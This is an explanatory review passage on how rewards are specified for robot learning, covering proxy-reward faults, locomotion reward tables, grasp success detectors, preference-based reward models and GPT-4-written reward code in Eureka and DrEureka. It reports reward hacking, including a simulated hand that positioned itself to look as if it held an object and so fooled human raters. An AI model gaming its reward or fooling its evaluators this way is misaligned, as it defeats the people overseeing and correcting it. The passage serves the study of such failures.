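A fault in a reward may do no harm until a policy is capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated problems: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each faulty reward and measured the true reward as well. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly at a particular size.

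In one of the abrupt cases, a policy controlled some of the cars in traffic merging onto a motorway. The aim was to keep the average journey short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average journey time also rose because the cars on the ramp never completed their journeys.

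The true reward also depended on factors other than network size. Finer control over acceleration lowered it in the traffic problem, and in the Atari game it first rose with training and then fell.

Pan and colleagues sort the faults into three types. A designer can give the right quantities the wrong weights, use a different quantity to capture the same idea (speed instead of journey time), or measure the right quantity over too small an area. For the cup and the sink, these might be too small a penalty for rough handling, a reward for putting the cup near the sink instead of in it, and a camera that sees only half the counter.

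Good agreement between a proxy reward and the true reward on early rollouts is weak evidence about what a stronger policy will do later. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards on 30 rollouts per policy and found a clear positive correlation in most cases, including cases where the trained policy exploited the proxy's fault.

The researchers built the faults in deliberately, so the rate of five out of nine does not measure how often ordinary rewards fail. Some faults were harmless. When the researchers rewarded the Atari plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points. None of the nine cases involved a robot, but the mechanism does not depend on the domain. A designer who has tuned a reward on a clumsy policy has not tested it on a skilful one.

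Pan and colleagues also tried to catch faulty policies automatically, by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than chance on at least one problem. Later work tries to fix the reward instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a hand-written reward with human preferences, which means people must again take part in the process. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards, so that the policy gains less by exploiting a quirk of any one of them.

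### Walking robots and a robot hand

Hand-written rewards work very well for legged robots. Designers commonly combine a term for the task with terms for how the robot should move. For example, *No More Marching* (2025) trains humanoid robots to walk to nearby positions. Its reward is a sum of progress towards the target, a natural walking style, and regularisation, which covers energy use, smoothness and hardware limits.

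*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives a full example for a four-legged robot that follows speed commands. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, then measured how well the physical robot kept to the commanded speed and how it reacted to pushes.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Match between commanded and actual speed | 5 |
| Angular velocity | Match between commanded and actual turning rate | 5 |
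| Gait | Feet moving in the intended pairs | 10 |
| Feet air time | Time in the air beyond 0.175 seconds | 5 |
| Foot clearance | Feet lifted to about 8 cm | 5 |
| Base orientation | Tilt of the body | −5 |
| Base motion | Rolling and pitching of the body | −2 |
| Action smoothness | Change from one action to the next | −1.5 |
| Air time variance | Differences in air time between feet | −1 |
| Foot slippage | Speed of a foot while it touches the ground | −1 |
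| Joint velocity | Speed of the joints | −0.015 |
| Joint torque | Effort of the motors | −0.0005 |
| Joint acceleration | Jerky joint movement | −0.0002 |
| Foot force | Squared force on each foot | −0.00002 |

Only the two velocity terms describe the task, while the other twelve describe how the designers think a robot should walk. This would put the reward near the high-knowledge end of the classification by Nelson and colleagues. The weights differ so widely partly because the quantities have different units. For example, a foot that presses on the ground with 100 newtons reduces the reward by $100^2 \times 0.00002 = 0.2$ per step, which is small compared with the velocity terms but not negligible.

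These terms don't have the form that the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires, so nothing guarantees that the policy that maximises their sum is also the best at following commands. On its own, the air-time term would reward ever longer leaps. The other terms limit this, so changing one weight can mean adjusting several others.

Recent work needs fewer reward terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms, and gets a physical humanoid to walk with fewer than ten. The main terms reward the robot for following the commanded speed and turning rate and for every time step on which it has not fallen, and penalise extreme postures. *OmniRetarget* (2025), which calls the tuning of many terms "tedious and fragile", needs only five for humanoids that carry and climb on objects. Its policies imitate reference motions,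 and the researchers put their effort into making those motions clean. These motions supply much of the knowledge about good movement that designers used to write into the reward.

The same approach has worked for handling objects inside a robot hand. In 2018 OpenAI trained a policy in simulation to turn a block to a requested orientation, then ran it on a physical five-fingered hand. At each step the reward was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and the target, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. Turning the block away from the target and back again therefore gave a net reward of zero.

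All these rewards rely on the simulator, which provides the exact position, speed and contact forces of every object. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), for example, penalises landing forces above 1,100 newtons and feet that move up or down faster than 1.5 metres per second within 10 cm of the ground. A programmer can write either rule in a line of code.

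Training ends before the policy runs on the physical robot, so the robot never has to compute the reward and needs only the policy's inputs. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), on low-cost terrain mapping for a walking humanoid, lists these inputs separately from the privileged information that exists only during training. They include the robot's acceleration, its rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, and the positions and velocities of its 18 joints. To prepare the policy for the reality gap, *Loco-Loco-RL* varied joint properties in the simulator by up to 50% in either direction. This is a more systematic version of the noise that evolutionary roboticists added to their simulators.

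### When the reward has to be sensed

If a robot learns on physical hardware, every term in its reward has to be computed from sensor readings. For the walking robot in the table, joint encoders and an inertial sensor easily provide joint measurements, tilt and rotation. Speed over the ground is harder to measure, since adding up accelerations also adds up their errors. Detecting foot slippage requires both a contact sensor and an estimate of how fast the foot is moving. Even the velocity term, the most important part of the reward, would depend on an estimate that the policy could learn to distort.

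Poor sensors can prevent designers from using the reward they want. In an early case from 2004, researchers trained a small physical LEGO robot to follow a marked path and rewarded it for staying on the path. It could drive forward, left or right, and they expected it to follow the bends. Instead it learned to zigzag slowly backwards, which let it cover the straight first stretch again and again. A reward based on its position would have prevented this, but the robot could not sense its position adequately, so the researchers had to add a reward for choosing the forward action.

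Manipulation is harder still, because the most important quantities describe the object rather than the robot. An arm's joint encoders don't measure where a cup is. Popov and colleagues point out that computing their reward on a real arm would require extra instruments to locate the two bricks. A tracking error of 1 cm would matter a good deal when the reward depends on reaching a height of 3 cm. The fingers also tend to block a camera's view of the brick just as they close on it.

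Some tasks are simple enough to instrument. Popov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues in which two physical arms, each fitted with a hook, took about two hours to learn to pull a door open. The reward had one term for the distance between hook and handle and another for how far the door was from the desired angle. The arm and the door began every episode in the same position. Because a door turns on a hinge, a single angle describes its position. A cup on a crowded counter is harder to track because it can move in any direction, tip over, roll behind a plate or break.

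Hand-writing rewards takes more work when a robot has many different tasks. A walking robot can use one reward for every speed command, so its designers can justify spending weeks on weights that will be used for the robot's whole life. A household arm might need one formula for the cup, another for the drawer and a third for folding a towel, whose shape can't be captured in a short list of numbers. Each formula would need its own sensors and, based on the evidence from Booth and colleagues, would probably contain mistakes.

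Popov and colleagues were already working on policies that used camera images instead of measured brick positions, and had reached about 80% success at grasping. These policies don't need trackers for their inputs, but an arm learning on a real table still needs something to detect when the brick has left the table.

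## Success detectors and rewards learned from human labels

A robot arm's gripper can often detect whether the arm has picked something up. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, used this to score over 800,000 grasp attempts without labelling any by hand. They recorded the attempts over two months, with 6 to 14 arms running at a time.

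### Grasping, a task that scores itself

After each attempt, the software read the position of the gripper's fingers. If they had stopped more than 1 cm apart, something was between them, and the attempt counted as a success. This rule missed thin objects, so the researchers added a drop test. The arm moved out of view and a camera photographed the bin. The arm then released anything it was holding, and the camera took another photograph. A difference between the photographs meant that an object had fallen back into the bin. Both photographs were taken after the attempt, so merely stirring the bin during the attempt created no difference between them and did not count as a success.

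With these labels, the researchers trained a neural network to predict, from a camera image and a proposed gripper movement, whether a grasp would succeed. The arm then chose the movement predicted most likely to succeed. On unfamiliar objects it failed in 20% of grasps, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system that used a depth sensor. Training on more data greatly reduced failures. In a bin-emptying test, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed in 47.5% of grasps, compared with 17.5% for the final network.

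People only switched the robots on and changed the objects in the bins. According to Google Research's *Deep Learning for Robots*, the 800,000 attempts amount to about 3,000 robot-hours. Scoring and resetting the attempts by hand, at 2.4 minutes each, would have taken people 32,000 hours.

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used the drop test as a reward for reinforcement learning. The arm received 1 if it was holding an object above a certain height at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for every time step before that. To bootstrap learning, they collected the first data with a crude scripted policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts over four months. Staff changed the objects every four hours during business hours and left the robots unattended at night and at weekends.

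A policy trained only on these recordings grasped unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After another 28,000 attempts by the policy as it trained, the success rate rose to 96% over 714 grasps. The reward did not specify how to grasp, and the policy developed several methods of its own. It pushed the pieces of a block puzzle apart before grasping one, knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip, and let go of slipping objects to grasp them again.

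The researchers reviewed the 28 attempts scored as failures in the final test and found that 3 were successes the image comparison had missed, probably because the objects were small. Reviewing failures can reveal only false negatives, so this check did not measure the rate of false positives.

This kind of scoring works for grasping because a held object has physical effects that cheap sensors can measure, and the same test works for almost any object. Dropping the object also returns it to the bin, which resets the task. Shirt folding has no such test, because the gripper is empty at the end whether the shirt is folded or crumpled, and before-and-after pictures show that the cloth has moved but not whether it is folded well. Even for grasping, the test is not enough when the instruction names an object, since finger position doesn't show whether the gripper is holding a carrot or a banana.

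### Detectors trained on labelled images

*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained one policy on 12 tasks, most of which named an object or a place, such as lifting a carrot or putting something in a particular section of a divided plate. The reward came from a success detector, a neural network that takes images from the end of an episode and outputs a probability of success for each task.

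To collect the first training data for a success detector, a person filmed outcomes instead of demonstrating the task. In one video there was always something on the plate, and in a matching video the plate stayed empty. The person then filmed another pair with different lighting, objects and background, so that the detector would not learn to associate success with irrelevant details such as a hand in the picture. This took about 30 minutes per task. The robot still reached situations during practice that the detector misjudged, so people kept labelling new images and retraining the detector until they had about 5,000 labelled images per task.

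Some labels needed no extra work, since a success at lifting the carrot counts as a failure at lifting the banana. Even if people had made every label, the 12 tasks would have needed about 60,000, or one for every 13 of the 800,000 episodes the robots recorded over 16 months. A motorised bin tipped the objects back between episodes, so the robots could run day and night.

The detectors used three cameras, although the policy used only one. People often could not tell from a single camera whether the task had succeeded.

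The researchers tested the detectors on images from a robot whose data they had excluded from training. False positive rates were 2% or less and false negative rates 10% or less. Even a low false positive rate can put many errors in the data when successes are rare. In the test for lifting a bottle, 430 images showed successes and 6,042 showed failures. With 5% false negatives and 1% false positives, the detector would accept about 409 successes and 60 failures, so roughly one in eight accepted images would show a failure.

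Wrong-object failures were harder to reject. The detector for lifting the milk carton classified 9% of outcomes from other tasks as successes, though its false positive rate on its own task rounded to zero.

A trained detector can also score old recordings for a new task. The robots had collected 5,400 episodes for lifting a toy sausage, but recordings from the more general task of lifting any object contained another 11,200 successful sausage lifts and 740,000 failures. A policy trained on the sausage episodes and the extra successes succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task policy, which also used failures from other tasks, succeeded 39% of the time. Part of that gain may have come from learning the other tasks, but finding so many relevant failures by hand would have been impractical.

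The policy averaged 58% across all 12 tasks and 89% on lifting any object. To add two tasks with a cloth, the researchers had to define and train new detectors, so human work still grew with the number of tasks.

### A policy against its classifier

In MT-Opt, people had to keep labelling images because training changes what the robot does. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) had already warned that a policy can learn to exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward.

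Suppose a classifier has learned from photographs of a cup in a sink and a cup on a counter. None of them shows the arm blocking the camera, so the classifier's output for such an image is close to arbitrary. If the output happens to be high, the robot earns a reward the first time its arm blocks the camera by chance, and reinforcement learning then makes that movement more frequent. Ordinary test images would not reveal the fault, because the arm does not block the camera in those either.

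In Fu and colleagues' method, people supply only examples of success, and the negatives come from the policy's own behaviour. In each round, the robot runs the current policy, the classifier learns to distinguish the success examples from what the robot just did, and the policy then trains on the updated classifier. If the arm starts blocking the camera, images of the blocked camera become negatives, and the classifier learns to score them lower.

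With equal numbers of examples and policy images, an ideal classifier of this kind would give an image $s$ the score

$$D(s)=\frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_\pi(s)}$$

where $p_E(s)$ is how often $s$ occurs among the success examples and $p_\pi(s)$ is how often the policy produces it. A blocked camera never occurs among the examples, so it scores 0. A cup in the sink scores close to 1 while the policy rarely gets it there, and 0.5 once the policy produces that image as often as the examples do. Success therefore still beats the trick, but its score falls as the policy improves, because the software labels the policy's own successes as negatives. Fu and colleagues counter this by building the policy's action probabilities into the classifier, so that a separate part of it can estimate success.

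They also change what the policy maximises. A robot that adds up classifier scores can profit from lingering in a state that looks nearly right. Their method can instead maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. In the simplest case, this is

$$1-\prod_t (1-p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of success at step $t$. Repeating a certain success then earns nothing extra. But the formula treats the steps as independent, which is wrong if $p_t$ only reflects the classifier's uncertainty about one unchanging scene. An arm that hovers for 100 steps in a position rated 5% likely to be a success would get $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

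Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, added a way for the robot to ask a person for labels during training. The user first provides images of successful outcomes. As the robot trains, it shows the user selected images of its own and asks whether each one is a success. The answers can correct false positives and also real successes that the software had treated as negatives. People labelled only a tiny fraction of the images, and physical robots learned to arrange objects, place books and drape a cloth with one to four hours of practice per task. A robot can't use its gripper to check whether a cloth is draped correctly, so the method went beyond grasping tasks that robots can score themselves, but somebody had to be available to answer while the robot practised.

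### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour has no final image that shows success. A backflip, for example, begins and ends with the robot standing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. From the answers they trained a reward model $\hat r$, which gives a number to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

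$$\hat P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}},\qquad \hat R(A)=\sum_{t\in A}\hat r(o_t,a_t)$$

If the clips' totals are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$ is one point ahead and 95% if $A$ is three points ahead. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to fit people's answers as closely as possible, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise $\hat r$. New clips come from the policy as it changes, and the software prioritises pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Liang and colleagues later used comparisons between recordings to help train Robometer.

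In another simulated task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people who compared the clips preferred this behaviour, and the reward model learned their preference correctly. Neither a more accurate reward model nor more answers from people watching from the same camera angle would have helped. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

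This problem differs from the 2.31% disagreement that the TRI LBM Team found between groups of human judges. Random human errors mostly average out over many labels, but a trick that reliably fools people is rewarded each time, so training makes it more common. The extra cameras in MT-Opt reduce this risk. Gripper sensors avoid this particular illusion because they detect nothing between the fingers when the hand is only in front of the object.

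A learned reward can also fail when researchers reuse it to train a new policy. They usually judge a reward model by the final performance of the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used finished reward models to train new policies from random initializations. The new policies could fail in both small grid-like problems and continuous control. How badly they failed appeared to depend on the reward model's design and the recordings it had learned from.

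One likely reason is that the original policy and its reward model were trained together, with new labels closing each loophole the policy found. A fresh policy may explore in a different order and find loopholes that the original never reached. An ideal classifier of the kind in the formula for $D(s)$ would be even less reusable, since its score is 0.5 everywhere once the policy reproduces the examples. A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is sound, and a laboratory can't assume that labels collected for one training run will be enough for the next.

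### Scoring a folded shirt

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence developed a training method for laundry folding and espresso making that uses a much simpler human label of whether each episode succeeded. Each time step subtracts one point from the score, and a failed episode ends with a large additional penalty. A value function learns from these scores, and the software uses it to grade individual actions, so nobody has to identify which fold went wrong.

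People still demonstrate the tasks and step in to correct mistakes. The software marks all these corrections as good, which assumes the operator acted well. Speed is only a proxy for good folding, and a slow, careful movement can look like a setback.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, show why elapsed time is a poor measure of progress on a single recording. If the label for each video frame is the fraction of the episode that has passed, a fully flattened T-shirt can get anything from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took. SARM instead learns from videos that people have divided into stages, such as grabbing, flattening and folding. A frame at time $t$ in stage $k$ gets the progress score

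$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

where $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the start and end of the stage, $\bar\alpha_k$ is the average share of an episode that the stage takes, and $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the stages before it. Suppose grabbing takes 10% of an episode on average and flattening 50%. The moment when flattening ends then always scores 0.6, whether it took 20 seconds or two minutes.

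The model has one network that identifies the stage and another that estimates progress within it. For T-shirt folding, people marked the stages in 700 demonstrations. If most lasted one to three minutes, as is typical for a full fold, that is about 12 to 35 hours of video. They also marked serious mistakes, and the researchers excluded the recordings that contained them.

A model trained only on successful demonstrations tends to predict steady progress, so the researchers also played some frames backwards to provide examples of lost progress. In a test on 12 successful, 12 partially successful and 12 failed robot rollouts, SARM classified 35 of the 36 correctly. It classified 30 correctly without the reversed frames, and ReWiND, an earlier model trained on elapsed time, classified 27 correctly. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers set the boundary between partial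 success and failure at the median score of the unsuccessful rollouts, which suits a set with equal numbers of partial successes and failures.

Chen and colleagues then used SARM to weight 200 hours of demonstrations of uneven quality, giving more weight to moments after which the progress score rose. A policy trained by plain imitation on all the data folded a flattened shirt in 1 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in none. With SARM's weights, the policy folded the flattened shirt in 10 trials and the crumpled one in 8. Keeping only demonstrations shorter than two minutes gave 7 and 0, and weighting with ReWiND gave 6 and 3. With 12 trials each, the gain over plain imitation is convincing, but SARM's lead over ReWiND on the flattened shirt could easily be chance.

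### From weighting demonstrations to practice

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces these task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as picking, pouring, inserting and folding, plus a category for everything else. One network identifies the current action, which determines which parts of a second network estimate progress. The second network was trained on ten tasks together, from folding clothes to putting away an umbrella.

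On unseen demonstrations, its mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.036 for ReWiND and 0.093 for Robometer. This is 44% lower than the error of ReWiND, the best rival. The paper's headline figure of an 80% reduction applies only to the comparison with general-purpose models such as Robometer.

SARM2 returns to a time-based target, $-(T-t)/T$ for a frame at time $t$ in an episode of length $T$. This equals the elapsed fraction minus one, so it brings back the uneven labels that SARM was built to avoid. But Chen and colleagues found this target easier to adapt to robot rollouts of varying length. Access to the current action probably makes up for some of the noise.

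The researchers used SARM2 in SPIRAL, a framework in which a robot improves through practice. It starts with a policy trained on demonstrations, 20 hours for folding shorts and 10 hours for cleaning a whiteboard. People annotate 50 to 100 of that policy's rollouts once, and the researchers adapt SARM2 to them. The robot then practises in rounds of about 100 episodes. SARM2 scores every step, and reinforcement learning trains a small network that adds corrections to the original policy's actions.

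| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Demonstrations scored by SARM2 | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Practice, human success labels | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Practice, adapted Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Practice, SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

The three practice runs all started from the policy in the second row and lasted three rounds. Out of 44 trials, the policy succeeded in 38 after practice with SARM2, 28 with Robometer, and only 20 with human success labels. The automatic scores, which covered every step, were more useful here than the human labels. Those labels were probably accurate, but each gave a single yes or no for an episode that could last several minutes, and did not show which movements had helped.

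SPIRAL has not yet optimised its policy hard against its reward model. The robot practised for a few hundred episodes, compared with 5,040 in each *CriticHack* run, and a penalty kept its corrections small. People adapted the reward model only once, to rollouts from the weakest policy, whereas Fu and colleagues update their classifier in every round. A longer run could take the policy well beyond the behaviour in those rollouts. The small corrections also limit what the robot can learn, since they can adjust a movement but can't repair a wrong plan.

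An operator still has to reset the scene between practice episodes. The 21 actions come from 200 hours of recordings of 100 tasks, all from two-armed robots at tables. For a robot that moves around a room, Chen and colleagues expect to have to rebuild the list of actions and retrain the network that identifies them.

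## Language models that write reward code

Hand-written rewards and trained success detectors both require more human work for every new task. In 2023 several groups tried using a large language model (LLM) to write the reward formula. An LLM is trained on text and code and can write programs from a description. It receives a sentence about the task and a list of the simulator's variables, such as the positions of the gripper, the cup and the sink, and writes a reward function as a short program. The simulator runs that program at every step of training. Because the LLM never evaluates an episode itself, a few calls can supply the reward for millions of episodes.

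### From filling in a form to writing the formula

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the LLM fairly little to write. The researchers had prepared a set of reward terms, each of which measures how far some quantity, such as the height of the robot's body, is from a target. The total reward is

$$R=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\bigl(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\bigr)$$

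where $r_i$ is the difference from the target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns that difference into a penalty, and $w_i$ is a weight. The LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4, chooses the targets and the weights. It first fills in a form that describes the movement in ordinary sentences, and then translates the completed form into code. When the researchers left out the form and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded only the opening of the drawer, with no term for bringing the hand to the handle.

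This system plans movements instead of training a policy. Its planner searches in a simulator for the movements that score best over the next few moments, carries out the first of them and plans again. The robot responds at once, so a person can watch and correct it in words. Four instructions were enough to make a simulated four-legged robot stand up and moonwalk. The method reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks for that robot and for an arm with a five-fingered hand, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. The planner's motions were beyond what a physical arm could do, so the researchers added a reward term for steady movement, and the arm then pushed and grasped objects. But people have to write a new form for each type of robot, and GPT-4 can reward only what somebody has prepared a term for.

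In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the whole reward function. An expert first describes the simulator in Python classes that list the attributes of the robot and the objects. The software then runs GPT-4's code and sends back any error messages, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on GPT-4's rewards did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert rewards. GPT-4 also wrote a reward for the one-legged robot's backflip, which had taken Christiano and colleagues about 900 human comparisons. Xie, Zhao and colleagues judged all 100 test rollouts successful.

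Some tasks needed human feedback. After training, a person watched a video of the policy and commented on it, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. A simulated four-legged robot told to lie down did so upside down, and one comment fixed this. For stacking one cube on another, GPT-4's first rewards did not work reliably. Two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% if GPT-4 had also been given an expert reward for a different task, but helped much less if it had not. A physical arm then stacked real cubes using a policy from the simulator. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, looking only at the videos and learning curves.

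### Eureka, a search over reward programs

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also automated the comments. The system resembles the evolutionary algorithms of the 1990s, but it evolves a population of reward programs instead of controllers.

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. GPT-4 receives this code and a description of the task, so it can see which variables a reward could use.
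2. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward functions. Some of them crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. For each reward that runs, reinforcement learning trains a new policy in the simulator.
4. A fitness function scores each policy. For opening a cabinet, for example, it gives 1 if the drawer has moved more than 0.39 metres and 0 otherwise.
5. The software writes a summary of how training went with the best reward. It lists the value of each component of the reward, and the fitness, at about ten points during training. General advice follows, such as to rescale a component that is much larger than the others and to rewrite or drop one whose value hardly changes.
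6. GPT-4 receives the best reward and this summary, and writes the next 16.

Each search consists of five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 reward functions, each with its own training run. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

GPT-4 can see from the summary in step 5 why a reward did badly, as well as how badly. In one search, the task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the reward was $e^{v}+e^{h}$, where $v$ is speed and $h$ is torso height. By the end of training, the first term had grown to about 204, while the second had stayed near 3.3, so a small gain in speed raised the reward 62 times as much as an equal gain in height. GPT-4 changed the terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$, which cut the ratio to about five, and added a penalty for energy use. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.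 When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, without the values of the individual terms, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

The search selects reward code by its results, so it can select code that contains a mistake. For a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 proposed a penalty on spinning faster than 5 radians per second and wrote it as $e^{-10(\omega-5)}$, where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. This penalty is close to 1 just above the limit but almost zero at 6, so faster spins go practically unpenalized. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each candidate reward got only one training run, so luck may explain part of the gain, but nothing in the procedure would have caught the mistake.

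### Better than the experts?

The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with those that the designers of two simulation benchmarks had written, for 29 tasks and ten types of robot. To put different tasks on one scale, they used

$$\frac{S_{\text{Eureka}}-S_{\text{sparse}}}{\lvert S_{\text{human}}-S_{\text{sparse}}\rvert}$$

where each $S$ is the fitness of a policy trained on that reward, and the sparse reward is the fitness function itself. A score of 1 means as good as the human reward. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the human ones on all nine tasks of the first benchmark and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks of the second. That is the paper's headline figure of 83%, so "outperform" there includes ties. The average improvement was 52%, after the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 to stop a few extreme values from dominating.

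One of those extreme values, almost 12, came from the cabinet task. Eureka's reward for it included $e^{20x}$, where $x$ is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 for a closed drawer and about 2,440 at the success threshold, while the other two terms never exceed 1. The reward trained a much better policy than the human reward did, although an expert would probably avoid such a lopsided formula and the two rewards' values were negatively correlated (−0.30).

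The comparison is unfair in both directions. Ma and colleagues kept the learning algorithm's settings, which other people had tuned for the human rewards, and this favored the human rewards. Eureka had the advantage that its reward was the best of 400 candidates, chosen with the same fitness function used in the final comparison. The final score came from five new training runs, which removes most of the luck from that choice but not the tuning to one algorithm that Booth and colleagues found in human rewards.

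GPT-4's rewards were on average worse than the human ones at first and overtook them only after several rounds. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than a single round of 32. The advantage over experts therefore came from hundreds of training runs guided by feedback. An expert who tried as many rewards might have closed some of the gap, though few would try 400 for one task.

Eureka trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to move it through a sequence of orientations that makes up one spin. It kept the pen spinning for many cycles, while policies trained in only one of the two stages could not complete a single cycle.

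### The kettle that doesn't have to pour

Ma and colleagues also started the search from rewards that people had written. In one task, a simulated hand has to pour water from a kettle into a bucket held by another simulated hand. The policy trained on the human reward succeeded in 11% of cases. After GPT-4 revised the reward once, success rose to 91%.

For each hand, the human reward subtracted the sum of the distances between the five fingers and the handle. If both sums were below 0.7 metres, it also added $0.5-2d$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the kettle's spout to the bucket. This added term is negative whenever the spout is more than 0.25 metres from the bucket, so the hands could lose reward by reaching the handles. In training, the left hand's sum averaged 0.88 metres, so the hand mostly stayed outside the limit.

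GPT-4 kept all three parts but changed their proportions. The last part became $5(1-2d)$, which stays positive up to 50 cm, and the penalties for finger distance became much flatter. Moving the spout 1 cm closer now raised the reward about 35 times as much as reducing the right hand's sum by 1 cm, compared with twice as much under the human reward. Ma and colleagues suspect that people generally know which variables matter but are poor at combining them, and this example is consistent with that.

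The fitness function for this task counts a success whenever the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket. It doesn't check whether the kettle is tilted or whether any water, which the simulator represents as small balls, ends up in the bucket, so a policy can pass by holding a level kettle beside the bucket. The rise from 11% to 91% therefore means only that the spout reached the bucket more often. The share of episodes in which the kettle poured water into the bucket could be anywhere from zero to 91%.

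### From the simulator to a walking robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy from the original Eureka on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and the robot did not walk. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search for the highest fitness tends to favour rewards that penalise neither. The policy had also trained under only one set of physical constants.

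DrEureka adds an instruction for GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward, such as terms for smooth and stable movement. The software then tests the resulting policy in simulation, varying one physical parameter at a time, such as friction or motor strength, and records the range in which the policy still works. GPT-4 uses these ranges to choose which parameters to vary in the final training, and by how much. It proposes 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers train policies on each. They measure the results on a 5-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

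| Reward | Variation in physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Original Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Most of the gain appeared when GPT-4 chose the ranges of physics variation as well as the reward. With the human-chosen ranges, GPT-4's reward and the human reward gave almost the same speed, 1.35 and 1.32. The human policy also had a harder task, because it had learned to follow many different speed commands, while the DrEureka policies only had to run at one speed. The experiment does show that a reward nobody wrote by hand can produce a policy that walks well on a physical robot.

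In a second experiment, a low-cost robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as it could. The best of the 16 DrEureka policies turned it 9.4 radians, the average one 4.7, and the policy with the human design 3.2. But the average DrEureka policy dropped the cube after 16 seconds, while the policy with the human design never dropped it.

Ma and colleagues could not predict which of the 16 policies would do best on hardware, so they tried them all, which can damage a robot. When GPT-4 chose the ranges without the information from the simulator tests, 15 of the 16 policies made the robot move so violently that they often triggered the motors' protective cut-off.

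The researchers then chose a task for which no human-written reward existed, walking on top of a yoga ball. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory and for over four minutes in outdoor demonstrations. In the laboratory tests, a strap connected the robot to a person at the center to catch it if it fell.

### A person still defines success

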